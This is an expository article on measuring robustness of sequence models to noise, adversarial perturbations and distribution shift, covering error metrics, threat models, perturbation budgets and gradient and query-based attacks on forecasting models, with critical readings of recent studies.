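# Robustness of sequence models to adversarial perturbations and distribution shift: what is measured and what counts as improvement

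## What robustness means for a sequence model

A sequence model is a machine-learning model whose input is ordered data, such as hourly temperatures, daily share prices or the words of a sentence. Robustness, loosely defined, is how well the model keeps working when something alters its input or when the process behind the data changes. Both happen in ordinary use. For example, a temperature sensor can freeze at its last reading, or a trader can place false orders that move a price feed. *TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers rank forecasting models almost entirely by their average error on clean data, which doesn't measure how well the models work in either case.

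Sequence models perform three main tasks. In forecasting, the model predicts future values of a series. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, trained a model to predict one customer's electricity use over the next 12 hours from the past 84. In sequence classification, the model assigns a single label to the whole input, as when a smartwatch marks thirty seconds of heart signal as regular or irregular. In next-token prediction, the model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of one. A phone keyboard does this when it suggests the next word, and a large language model does it repeatedly, adding each output to the text before predicting the next.

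### The model families

A linear forecaster predicts each value as a weighted sum of past values, with weights that stay fixed after training. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is an RNN with gates that control how much of the old state it keeps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version of the LSTM.

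For each position, the Transformer uses attention to compute weights over the other positions in the window and combines their contents using those weights, so a reading from last week can affect the forecast directly. A state space model also carries a hidden state, but updates it by a linear rule, $s_{k+1} = As_k + Bx_k$, and computes its output from $Cs_k$, with nonlinear layers between these linear ones. Mamba is a language model of this kind whose update rule depends on the input.

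Time-series foundation models are models pretrained on many series from many fields and applied to a new series without further training. Their architectures vary. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) listed TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the leaders on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks.

### Noise, attack and shift

Let the input window be $x$, the outcome $y$, the model $f$, and the loss $\ell$, a number that grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. The training distribution $P$ generated the pairs $(x,y)$ in the training data, and the test distribution $Q$ generates the pairs the model receives later. The clean error is the average loss under $P$ with nothing altered. People use the word "robust" for three different things beyond clean error.

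One can ask for the average error when random noise $\varepsilon$ hits the input:

$$R_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x+\varepsilon),\,y\big)$$

One can ask for the error when an opponent picks the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

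Or one can leave the input alone and ask for the error when the data come from a different source:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\;\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big)$$

The set $S$ is the perturbation budget. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits both the share of time steps an attacker may change and the size of each change. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum error over $S$ exactly for a large network, so the adversarial error a test reports is only a lower bound on that maximum.

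A moving average that predicts tomorrow's value as the mean of the last 100 days shows how much the three answers can differ. If each of the 100 values moves up or down by 1 at random, the moves mostly cancel, and the forecast typically shifts by 0.1. An attacker with the same limit of 1 per day pushes every value in the same direction and shifts the forecast by 1, ten times as much. If nobody perturbs the inputs but the series, previously flat, starts to climb by 1 a day, the forecast trails the true value by about 50 after 100 days. The long window that protects this model well against noise also causes this large error when the trend changes.

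Noise tests can mislead when forecasts are scored only against noisy observations. *SynTSBench* (2025) adds noise to clean synthetic series, from none up to ten times the signal's power, and scores forecasts against both the noisy observations and the true signal. Every model's error against the noisy observations rises as noise is added, because no model can predict the noise in the outcome itself. Only the error against the true signal isolates the harm that noise does to the forecast.

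"Worst case" also has more than one meaning. In the attack formula, the maximum is taken inside the average, so the opponent may choose a new $\delta$ for every window. Zhao and colleagues take the maximum outside the average: they find the single fault setting (onset, duration, magnitude and so on) with the highest average error over all windows. Over the same set of alterations, this error can never exceed the per-window figure. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, average over mild and severe versions of each of eight sensor faults, then report the worst fault. Both benchmarks corrupt only the history and score forecasts against the true future. Under a distribution shift, the process that generates the future may also change.

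For text, the formulas need a different kind of $\delta$. Words are discrete, so a perturbation has to swap, insert or delete items in the sequence. A description of the 2022 NeurIPS workshop *Robustness in Sequence Modeling* lists this discreteness and the greater variety of shifts in sequence data among the reasons why methods built for images often fail to carry over.

### From errors to scores

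Two error measures dominate. With $n$ forecasts $\hat y_i$ and outcomes $y_i$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i-\hat y_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i-\hat y_i)^2$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) is in the same units as the data. The mean squared error (MSE) gives large errors extra weight, which also affects any measure computed from it. If a perturbation doubles every error, MAE rises by 100% and MSE by 300%. Comparisons also depend on the training loss. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) criticises comparisons by MAE in which only the proposed model was trained on absolute error, while its competitors were trained on squared error.

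Let $E$ be a model's error on clean data, $E'$ its error on perturbed or shifted data, and $E_{\text{base}}$ the error of a simple baseline on the same data as the model.

$$\text{absolute gap} = E'-E, \qquad \text{degradation} = \frac{E'-E}{E}, \qquad \text{skill} = 1-\frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{base}}}$$

Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for a model that only matches the baseline, and negative for a worse one. *$t_0$* (2026) explains that fev-bench combines tasks by subtracting the geometric mean of the ratios of model error to baseline error from 1, and that its baseline is a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season.

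Suppose a perturbation raises model A's error from 10 to 14 and model B's from 6 to 10.8. The baseline predicts the same constant for every input, so its error stays at 12.

| | A | B | Constant baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Perturbed error | 14 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Absolute gap | 4 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Degradation | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| Clean skill | 17% | 50% | 0% |
| Perturbed skill | −17% | 10% | 0% |

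B degrades more than A in both absolute and relative terms, but it has the lower error under perturbation. It is also the only one of the two still worth running, because A now does worse than a constant prediction. Ranking by degradation alone would put the constant prediction first, because it ignores its input and so cannot degrade.

A's error grows more slowly than B's, so A might do better under a strong enough perturbation. If both errors grow linearly with the budget, they meet at five times the original budget, where each is 30. But A becomes worse than the constant at half the original budget and B at one and a quarter times, so neither model is useful by the time A overtakes B. Real errors need not grow linearly, which is a good reason to plot error against budget, as Zhang and colleagues do. B's lead under perturbation may also just reflect its lead on clean data. Effective robustness,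 which is performance under shift beyond what the clean score predicts, is meant to check for this.

In real data too, a model that degrades less can have the higher error under faults. On air-quality readings from Beijing, Windmann and colleagues found that a GRU had the lowest error both on clean data and under its worst sensor fault, although TSMixer, a feed-forward network, degraded less. Zhao and colleagues found that faults raised the MSE of N-BEATS, a light neural forecaster, by 21.1 from a clean error of 0.45, and that of FEDformer, a Transformer, by 23.2 from 1.07. The average ratio of faulted to clean error was 55 for N-BEATS and 23 for FEDformer. By this ratio N-BEATS looks more than twice as fragile, even though its error under faults was lower, because its clean error was so small. For that reason Zhao and colleagues report the absolute gap, the ratio and the relative degradation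 side by side.

A baseline is useful because a change in the data can make the task harder for any model. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) notes that even a theoretically optimal system may then do worse. If a market becomes twice as volatile, and a model's error rises from 10 to 20 while the baseline's rises from 15 to 30, the model has degraded by 100% but its skill relative to the baseline is unchanged.

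The baseline can also make a skill score misleading. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the seasonal naive forecast copies from the same corrupted history that the models receive, and its MSE rises from 0.9 to 118.5. The MSE of DLinear, a linear forecaster, rises from 0.56 to 66.9. From these averages, DLinear's skill increases under faults from 38% to 44%, even though its error grows more than a hundredfold. A few extreme configurations dominate the faulted averages, so the exact figures should be given little weight. When inputs are altered, a baseline that does not depend on the altered values is safer. When the data shift, the baseline should be tested on the same new data as the model. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposes scaled errors, which divide by a simple forecast's error on the training period rather than the test period, so they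 cannot show whether the test period was harder.

### What order adds

Unlike unrelated photographs, the windows of a time series overlap, so altering one value changes several inputs. If the electricity forecaster's window moves forward one hour at a time, each meter reading appears in 84 successive inputs, and each hour receives 12 forecasts made at different times. A test that lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for every window can therefore assign 84 different false values to a single reading. That is possible for someone who intercepts every request to the model, but not for someone who tampers with the meter. Anand and Pappas model meter tampering by adding one attack signal to the whole series and averaging the damage over all windows.

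Overlap also makes errors depend on each other. Neighbouring windows in this set-up share 83 of 84 inputs and 11 of 12 target hours, so when one forecast is bad, the ones next to it usually are too. If each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, 1,000 windows give about as precise an estimate of the average error as 53 independent ones would. A gap between two models that looks decisive over 1,000 windows may therefore be due to one unusual fortnight.

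Some models feed their own outputs back in as inputs, so an error at one step can affect later predictions. The simplest example is a model that predicts each value as $a$ times the previous one. An error of size $d$ in the last reading becomes $a^h d$ after $h$ steps. Over 12 steps, the error shrinks to 0.28 of its original size if $a=0.9$ and grows to 3.1 times its original size if $a=1.1$. Anand and Pappas derive bounds for their state space forecaster in which this kind of instability amplifies the harm an attacker can do. The risk is similar for a language model, because a wrong token becomes part of the text it uses to compute all later tokens.

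Lastly, forecasters are tested on data from a later period than their training data. Developers of a photo classifier can hold back a random sample of images, but randomly splitting a time series would put nearly identical overlapping windows on both sides, and the model would train on values it should predict. Because the later period may already follow different rules, a forecaster's "clean" error tends to include some shift before anyone sets out to test for it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (Wu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) surveys theory that bounds the future error despite such shift. The bounds require the dependence between observations to fade as the time between them grows, and they include a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. That penalty can be large after an abrupt break, and developers can't estimate it beforehand because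 they have no data from the new regime.

### Robust to what, by which score, against whom

Current definitions of robustness lead to different judgments of A and B. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, measures robustness by the difference between a system's correctness with and without perturbation, which favours A. The criterion in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) is whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes. Only B passes if that tolerance is an error below 12, but only A passes if it is a degradation below 50%. A technical report that the EU has adopted as a standard describes robustness as maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances, as paraphrased in *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), and neither model is robust by that reading.

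Tamponi and colleagues conclude that robustness is not a fixed property of a system, and that a claim of robustness has to state both what should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. The example of A and B shows that the claim must also name the other model and the baseline used for comparison. "B is robust" specifies none of these, so no result could prove it wrong. A testable claim is that, on hourly electricity load forecast 12 hours ahead, B has a lower MAE than both A and a constant forecast when an attacker who knows the model's parameters may change each of the last eight readings by up to 5%. If that limit is raised to 25%, the claim may well fail, even though neither model has changed.

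## Choosing which perturbations count

In the claim about model B, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can change each of the last eight readings by 5%. Two people could still test this claim and get different answers. One might calculate the 5% from each reading, and the other from the series' range. One might let the attacker give the same reading a different false value in each successive window, or use later readings to choose that value, while the other forbids both. A threat model settles such questions before anyone runs an attack, by stating the attacker's goal, what they know and which changes they may make.

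### Goal and knowledge

An untargeted attack makes the forecast as bad as possible. A targeted attack steers it towards a shape chosen in advance. Zhang and colleagues build that shape from the model's own clean forecast $\hat x_\tau$:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat x_\tau + c(\tau)$$

With $a=2$ and $c=0$, the target is twice the clean forecast, and with a negative $a$ it is flipped. With $a=1$ and $c(\tau)=b\tau$, the target drifts further from the clean forecast at every step. An attacker could use this target to make an electricity supplier buy too much power without any single hour looking odd. The attacker then minimises the distance between the forecast and the target $y$.

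An untargeted attack also requires choosing what to push the forecast away from. The attack formula given earlier uses the true outcome, which a live attacker doesn't have yet, so Zhang and colleagues use the clean forecast instead. If the clean forecast is 10 and the outcome turns out to be 12, pushing the forecast to 12 counts as much as pushing it to 8, even though a forecast of 12 has no error.

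A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute the gradient, which shows which way to move each input to raise the loss. Other attackers can only submit inputs and observe the forecasts. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient-free methods of this kind against forecasters built on language models. The threat model should also include the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues cap one of their attacks at 500 queries. Estimating the gradient one reading at a time takes at least 129 queries for a window of 128 readings, so this attacker can make at most three complete estimates.

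An attacker who cannot even query a model can train a substitute, compute false readings that fool it, and feed the same readings to the real model. In *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) measured how much weaker this makes the attack. On electricity consumption data, their attack raised the MSE of four models by 25.7% on average when they computed it on the model under attack, and by 8.0% when they computed it on one of the others. On road traffic data, the figures were 9.5% and 2.1%. A model that withstands the substitute attack may therefore still be vulnerable if its parameters leak.

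### The size of a change

Three norms are commonly used to limit a perturbation $\delta$. The L0 norm counts the steps that change, the L2 norm is $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, $\max_i|\delta_i|$.

| Perturbation | Altered series | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike (0, 0, 0, 0, 2) | 20, 21, 22, 21, 22 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Offset (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 21, 22, 23, 22, 21 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |
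| Zigzag (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | 21, 20, 23, 20, 21 | 5 | 2.24 | 1 |

An L-infinity limit of 1 allows the offset and the zigzag but not the spike. An L0 limit of 1 or an L2 limit of 2.1 allows only the spike.

The choice of norm can decide which model looks more robust. Suppose one linear forecaster gives each of the five readings a weight of 0.2, and another uses weights of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. For weights $w_i$, the most an attacker can shift the forecast is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ under an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ under an L2 limit. If the attacker can alter only one reading, by at most $\epsilon$, the largest shift is $\epsilon\max_i|w_i|$. With $\epsilon=1$, both forecasts can shift by 1 under L-infinity, but under L2 the first can shift by 0.45 and the second by 0.65. With only one reading altered, the limits are 0.2 and 0.6, so the second forecast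 can shift three times as far. The L-infinity result applies if an attacker controls the whole feed, and the single-reading result applies if they have access only briefly.

The budget that Zhang and colleagues use combines two of these norms:

$$S=\{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_0\le rL,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $L$ is the window length and $r$ is the share of steps the attacker may alter. With $L=128$ and $r=0.25$, the attacker alters 32 readings, and there are about $10^{30}$ ways to choose them. Zhang and colleagues choose the last 32 by default because they found readings near the forecast boundary to be the most sensitive. This shortcut is reasonable, but it could understate the worst case for a model that relies on the same hour of the previous day. Su and colleagues describe an earlier method that masks each step in turn to score its importance, then keeps only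 the changes at the highest-scoring steps.

Because $r$ is the share of readings the attacker can alter, a longer window also gives the attacker more readings to alter. Zhang and colleagues report that lengthening the window from 128 to 512 steps at $r=0.5$ raised the error under attack more than sevenfold, but the attacker also altered 256 readings instead of 64. If the threat is someone with access to a meter for one day, the number of altered readings should stay fixed as the window grows.

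### Five per cent of what?

A limit of 0.25 means nothing without a scale. Zhang and colleagues say they adapt the limit to each series by the rule $\epsilon^*=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{var}(x)$. Variance is in squared units, so if the series has standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit expressed in standard deviations is

$$\frac{\epsilon^*}{\sigma}=\frac{\epsilon\sigma^2}{\sigma}=\epsilon\sigma$$

With $\epsilon=0.25$, a series with a standard deviation of 10 has a limit of 25, or 2.5 standard deviations, while a series with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a limit of 0.0025, or 0.025 standard deviations. The relative limit also depends on the units. For a household load with a standard deviation of 0.5 kilowatts, it is an eighth of a standard deviation, but for the same load recorded in watts, it is 125 standard deviations. All six models in the study rescale each input window by its own statistics,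 so switching to watts would hardly affect their clean forecasts, but it would allow perturbations a thousand times larger relative to the load.

The problem disappears if the data are first standardized by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The variance is then 1, so every series gets a limit of 0.25 standard deviations. Some details suggest that the data were standardized. The white-box attack moves each reading by 0.05 per iteration for 300 iterations, so by 15 at most. One series counts daily births in the United States, which number in the thousands. The attack raised one model's forecast error about thirtyfold, which a change of 15 births in the input could hardly do. The flipped target also makes more sense on standardized data. On raw data, setting $a=-1$ would turn a sales forecast of 10, 11 and 12 into −10, −11 and −12, which are implausible sales figures.

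But Zhang and colleagues also write that the perturbations apply to "raw inputs", and their pseudocode uses $\epsilon$ without the variance. In the abstract of the December 2025 revision, they call the budgets "normalized" but don't give the formula, and the preprint's listing has no link to code that would show which rule they used. Anyone comparing a new model with these results should standardize the data and report the limit in standard deviations, rather than copy the printed rule.

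Su and colleagues allow each value to change by up to 10% of itself, so the allowed change depends on where the scale's zero lies. A reading of 20 °C may change by 2 °C, but the same temperature recorded as 68 °F may change by 6.8 °F, or 3.8 °C. A solar panel's zero output at night can't change at all. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) scales household power data to run from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum of an initial stretch, and shows an attack with a limit of 0.05. That limit is 5% of the initial range, so a single extreme reading in that stretch loosens it for all later data.

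### One reading, one false value

Su and colleagues limit the perturbation budget to what meter tampering allows by giving each time point $t$ a single change $p_t$, shared by every window that contains the point. Their attack sums the gradients from these windows and moves $p_t$ in the direction that raises the total loss. In their tests, inputs and forecasts are both 96 steps long, so most readings appear in 96 windows, and a change that worsens one forecast may improve another.

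The older attacks that Su and colleagues compare against treat every window separately. To make these attacks consistent, they took the changes that different windows proposed for a time point and picked one at random. On the electricity data, the best of the older attacks then raised the average MSE by 8.4%, compared with 25.7% for the new one. On the traffic data, one standard attack adapted this way slightly lowered one model's error. Consistent attacks therefore work better when they are designed for consistency from the start. But random picking breaks up combinations of changes that worked together, so these results are little guide to how the older attacks do in their original setting. They also can't show how much the consistency requirement protects a model, because both the old and new attacks obey it here.

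Consistency also changes what a limit on the number of altered steps means. Model B's attacker may alter the last eight readings in the window. An hour later, the oldest of those eight is ninth from the end, so it must either return to its true value or exceed the limit. A meter reading in a stored record wouldn't change back. If the altered readings stay false and the attacker continues, their number grows until they fill all 84 hours of the window. For a tampered meter, the limit has to apply to the whole series, for example as one eight-hour spell per week.

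Su and colleagues also let their attacker use future values. They compute the loss from true outcomes, and the windows that contain time $t$ include the one that starts there, whose forecast runs to $t+191$. The attacker therefore chooses $p_t$ knowing the next 191 steps, which is almost eight days of hourly data. Someone who doctors an archive before others test models on it could do this, but someone tampering with a live meter has to choose $p_t$ using only $x_1,\dots,x_t$ and can't revise it later.

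Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues study a live attacker, who knows the model's parameters but has only a rolling buffer of recent data. A small neural network forecasts power use one step ahead, and a second model gives a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The attacker attacks when the interval is unusually wide compared with recent ones. They report that attacks on fewer than 10% of time steps multiplied the error by up to 2.42.

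This figure is a root mean squared error over the attacked steps only. If a tenth of the steps had 2.42 times the usual error and the rest were unaffected, the error over the whole stream would rise by about 22%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe wide intervals as a sign of high confidence, but a wide interval normally means that the forecast is uncertain. Their rule therefore probably selects steps that are hard to forecast anyway, and some of the error on those steps would then be unrelated to the attack. Only a comparison with the clean error on the same steps can show how much the attack added.

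### When are two series close?

The offset and the zigzag in the table have identical norms, but an operator might mistake the offset for a warm afternoon and would spot the zigzag at once. Norms don't depend on the order of the readings. A smoothness limit takes order into account, for example by capping the sum of squared differences between successive changes, $\sum_t(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)^2$. This sum is 0 for the offset and 16 for the zigzag.

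A related option is to limit the perturbation to a frequency band. Any perturbation is a sum of fast and slow waves, and the budget may permit only the slow ones, which look like a sensor drifting out of calibration. Zhang and colleagues use this limit in one version of their query-only attack, and in another they use wavelets, which are short waves confined to part of the window. The wavelet version did the most damage. The slow-wave version did the least, less than changes to single points, so a band limit can weaken an attack considerably.

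Su and colleagues mention an earlier attack that uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two series as vectors. Cosine similarity is a poor limit on its own, because multiplying every reading by 10 leaves it at 1. In *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) require the altered series to stay close to the original in features such as mean and standard deviation. But 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 have the same mean and standard deviation and opposite trends, so a limit based on such statistics must be combined with another if the model's task depends on the trend.

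Dynamic time warping tolerates differences in timing. It matches each reading in one series to one or more readings in the other, keeping both in order, and finds the matching with the smallest total difference. The cost of matching the first $i$ readings of $x$ to the first $j$ of $x'$ is

$$D(i,j)=|x_i-x'_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\,D(i,j-1),\,D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The series 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 have an L2 distance of 7.1 but a dynamic time warping distance of 0, because warping matches the peaks to each other and the extra zeros to other zeros. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, argue that warping distance suits time series better than L2 distance does. Their argument is convincing for classification, which is their subject, because a heartbeat that arrives slightly late usually keeps its label. It is weaker for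 forecasting. If demand peaks an hour later than usual today, tomorrow's peak may well be late too, and a model that ignores the delay would then predict it too early.

Perturbation budgets in forecasting all have some version of this problem. A false reading doesn't change the future, so the correct forecast stays the same. But if a false rise looks just like a real one, no model can adjust its forecast for the real rise without also adjusting it for the false one. A wider budget allows more histories that normally lead to a different outcome, which increases the error of even the best possible forecaster.

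### Rewording without changing the meaning

Editing a text can change the correct output. Replacing "raised" with "cut" in "The bank raised interest rates" should change the translation, so a model that gives the same translation for both sentences is wrong. Limiting the number of edited words does not prevent this, because changing a single word can change the meaning.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose a test for this. Let $s_{\text{src}}$ be the similarity in meaning between the original and the altered source sentence, from 0 to 1. Let $d_{\text{tgt}}$ be the relative fall in the translation's score against a reference translation, or 0 if the score doesn't fall. The attack succeeds if

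$$s_{\text{src}}+d_{\text{tgt}}>1$$

An edit succeeds only if the translation loses a larger share of its meaning than the source does. For example, an edit that leaves the source 90% similar to the original and cuts the translation score by 30% succeeds, with a sum of 1.2. An edit that cuts the score by 50% does more damage to the translation, but it fails if it leaves the source only 40% similar, because the sum is then 0.9.

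Michel and colleagues compared three automatic similarity scores with human ratings. The closest match was chrF, which counts the short runs of characters two sentences share. They then attacked systems that translate Czech, German and French into English. When the attack could substitute any word, it often destroyed the meaning of the source. When they restricted it to substituting words the model represents similarly, or to swapping letters within a word, the source kept more of its meaning and the translations still changed a great deal.

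The similarity score is the weak point because it can miss a change in meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" share nearly all their characters, so they get a high chrF score, and the attack would count as successful even if the model translated the second sentence correctly. Human readers should check a sample of the edits regardless of the score.

Later studies reword whole questions put to language models, or the prompts around them. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six benchmarks and tested 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, kept the questions and varied the prompt template, testing seven models with 12 templates. They traced much of the apparent sensitivity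 to the marking, because rigid answer matching rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. When a language model judged the answers, the scores varied much less. The two results are compatible, because rewording a question can make it harder or less clear, and changing the template does this less often. But a drop in score after rewording is evidence of fragility only if the marking accepts every correct answer. Both studies test a limited set of ordinary rewordings, so neither measures the worst case.

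### What the report has to state

For text, a reproducible budget specifies the unit of change (characters, words or whole sentences), the number of edits, the similarity measure and its threshold, the share of edits that human readers accepted, and the marking rule. For a time series, if the threat is a tampered meter, the entries below would complete the claim about model B.

| What to state | Entry for model B |
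|---|---|
| Goal | Raise the MAE against the true load |
| Knowledge of the model | All parameters, unlimited queries |
| Knowledge of the data | Readings up to the current hour, none later |
| Inputs open to change | Past load only |
| Scale | Kilowatts, not standardized |
| Size of each change | At most 5% of the true reading |
| Number and place of steps | One spell of eight consecutive hours per week |
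| Overlapping windows | The same false value in every window that contains the reading |
| Limits on shape | None on smoothness, frequency, summary statistics or warping distance |

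## Running an attack and checking that it was strong enough

Once the threat model is settled, the attacker has to find the most damaging perturbation it allows. This takes one calculation for a linear forecaster, but a neural network requires a search, which can miss the worst case. A low error under attack may therefore mean that the model is stable, or only that the attacker searched badly.

### From one step to many

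Take a forecaster that gives the latest reading a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.3 and the one before that −0.1. The attacker may move each reading by up to 0.5. To raise the forecast as far as possible, they raise the first two readings and lower the third:

$$0.6(0.5)+0.3(0.5)+(-0.1)(-0.5)=0.5$$

If each reading instead has an independent random error, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation of each error is 0.29 and that of the forecast is

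$$0.29\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.20$$

Only about one random draw in 430 moves the forecast by more than 0.45. The gap between random draws and the worst case grows with the length of the window, as in the earlier example of the 100-day moving average. With a long window, no realistic number of random draws would come close to the worst case.

The attacker only needed the sign of each weight. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) extends this to any model with a gradient. It moves every input by the full limit $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

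$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\big)$$

This is the exact worst case for a linear forecaster, but a neural network's gradient describes the loss only near the starting point, so the loss may start to fall before the step ends.

In a targeted attack, a single step can fail even on the linear model. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the forecast by 0.2. A full step raises it by 0.5, which leaves it 0.3 above the target, further away than at the start. Steps of size 0.05 each raise the forecast by 0.05, so the attacker reaches the target after four.

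Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses small steps of this kind:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered input.
3. Move each reading by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any change that exceeds the limit back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss so far.

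In symbols, with $\Pi_S$ for the projection onto the permitted set,

$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta^k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f(x+\delta^k),y))\big)$$

Some iterative attacks don't have a random start. The supplement to *On the Role of Temporal Granularity* (2026) notes that the basic iterative method, unlike PGD, starts from the original input. In forecasting, an attack that starts there may never change the input. If the attacker measures damage by the distance from the clean forecast, the loss is $(f(x+\delta)-f(x))^2$, which is at its minimum and has zero gradient at $\delta=0$. The untargeted attack of Zhang and colleagues measures damage this way, so it has to start elsewhere.

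One random start may not be enough either. Suppose an attack can change only one reading, by an amount $\delta$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The error is $1-0.2\delta$ until $\delta$ reaches 0.2, then rises by 2 per unit. At $\delta=0$, lowering the reading increases the error, so FGSM, or PGD started at zero, ends at −0.5 with an error of 1.1. The true worst case is at +0.5, where the error is 1.56. PGD reaches it only from a start above 0.2, and 30% of random starts lie there. The probability that every start misses it is 17% with five starts and 3% with ten.

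### Attacks by queries alone

An attacker who can't compute the gradient can estimate it by raising one reading at a time by a small amount $\mu$ and dividing the change in loss by $\mu$. On the linear forecaster, four queries (one with clean inputs and one per reading) recover the weights exactly. Zero-order optimization (ZOO) uses such finite differences and then updates the perturbation as PGD does.

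The number of queries limits how strong this attack can be. Zhang and colleagues' cap allows only three complete gradient estimates, which at their step size of 0.05 move a reading by no more than 0.15. They compared the attacks at a limit of 0.5, so ZOO could use less than a third of the allowed change. Unsurprisingly, it did the least damage of the three kinds of attack they tried, but this is little evidence of how finite differences would perform with more queries.

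The simple black-box attack (SimBA) changes the input step by step without estimating a gradient. It picks a direction at random, such as a single reading or a wavelet, and tries a step forwards. If the loss rises, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries a step backwards, and if that fails too, it leaves the input as it was. It then picks a direction it hasn't tried yet.

The order in which SimBA tries directions can change how far it moves the forecast. Suppose an attacker uses steps of 0.5 on the linear forecaster to push the forecast away from its clean value in either direction. If SimBA starts with the reading of weight −0.1, raising it lowers the forecast by 0.05, and SimBA keeps the step. Raising the other two readings then increases the forecast by 0.3 and 0.15, for a total change of 0.40. SimBA never revisits the first reading, so it misses the worst case of 0.5. It reaches 0.5 if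 it starts with the reading of weight 0.6.

Natural evolution strategies fall between these two methods. The attacker draws many random perturbations, weights each by the loss it produces, and uses the weighted average as a rough estimate of the gradient. To save queries, *TSFAdv* directs this search towards the frequencies a forecaster is most sensitive to.

### Six foundation models under attack

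Zhang and colleagues ran SimBA on the foundation models TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, using the published parameters without further training. They ran PGD for 300 steps on only the first four, because Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert values into discrete bins, which makes standard gradient attacks impractical. The eight datasets cover road traffic, cloud operations, electricity use, electricity transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. Each model received 128 readings and forecast up to 48 steps ahead. The attacker could change 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the readings, each by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which makes 16 budgets. The figures below are from the paper's May 2025 version.

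The study scores the damage by relative error deviation (RED). With $E_{\text{raw}}$ for the error of the clean forecast, $E_{\text{adv}}$ for the error under attack and $c$ for a small positive constant,

$$\text{RED}=\frac{E_{\text{adv}}-E_{\text{raw}}}{E_{\text{raw}}+c}$$

For an untargeted attack, RED is the degradation defined earlier, except for $c$. The error $E$ is the normalized MAE, which is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute outcomes. For a targeted attack, both errors are distances to the target and the numerator changes sign, so RED is 1 when the prediction matches the target exactly and 0 when the attack leaves its distance to the target unchanged.

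The RED scores for untargeted attacks must measure error against the true future, although the pseudocode uses the same reference for the score as for the attack, which in this case is the clean forecast. The distance of the clean forecast from itself is zero, so with that reference the denominator would shrink to $c$. If $c$ were 0.000001, a harmless change of 0.01 would score 10,000. RED could also never be negative, because $E_{\text{adv}}$ can't fall below zero, but the results range from −0.01 to 48.79. Measured against the true future, RED can be negative because pushing a forecast away from its clean value can bring it closer to the truth, as happened very slightly with UniTS on the births data.

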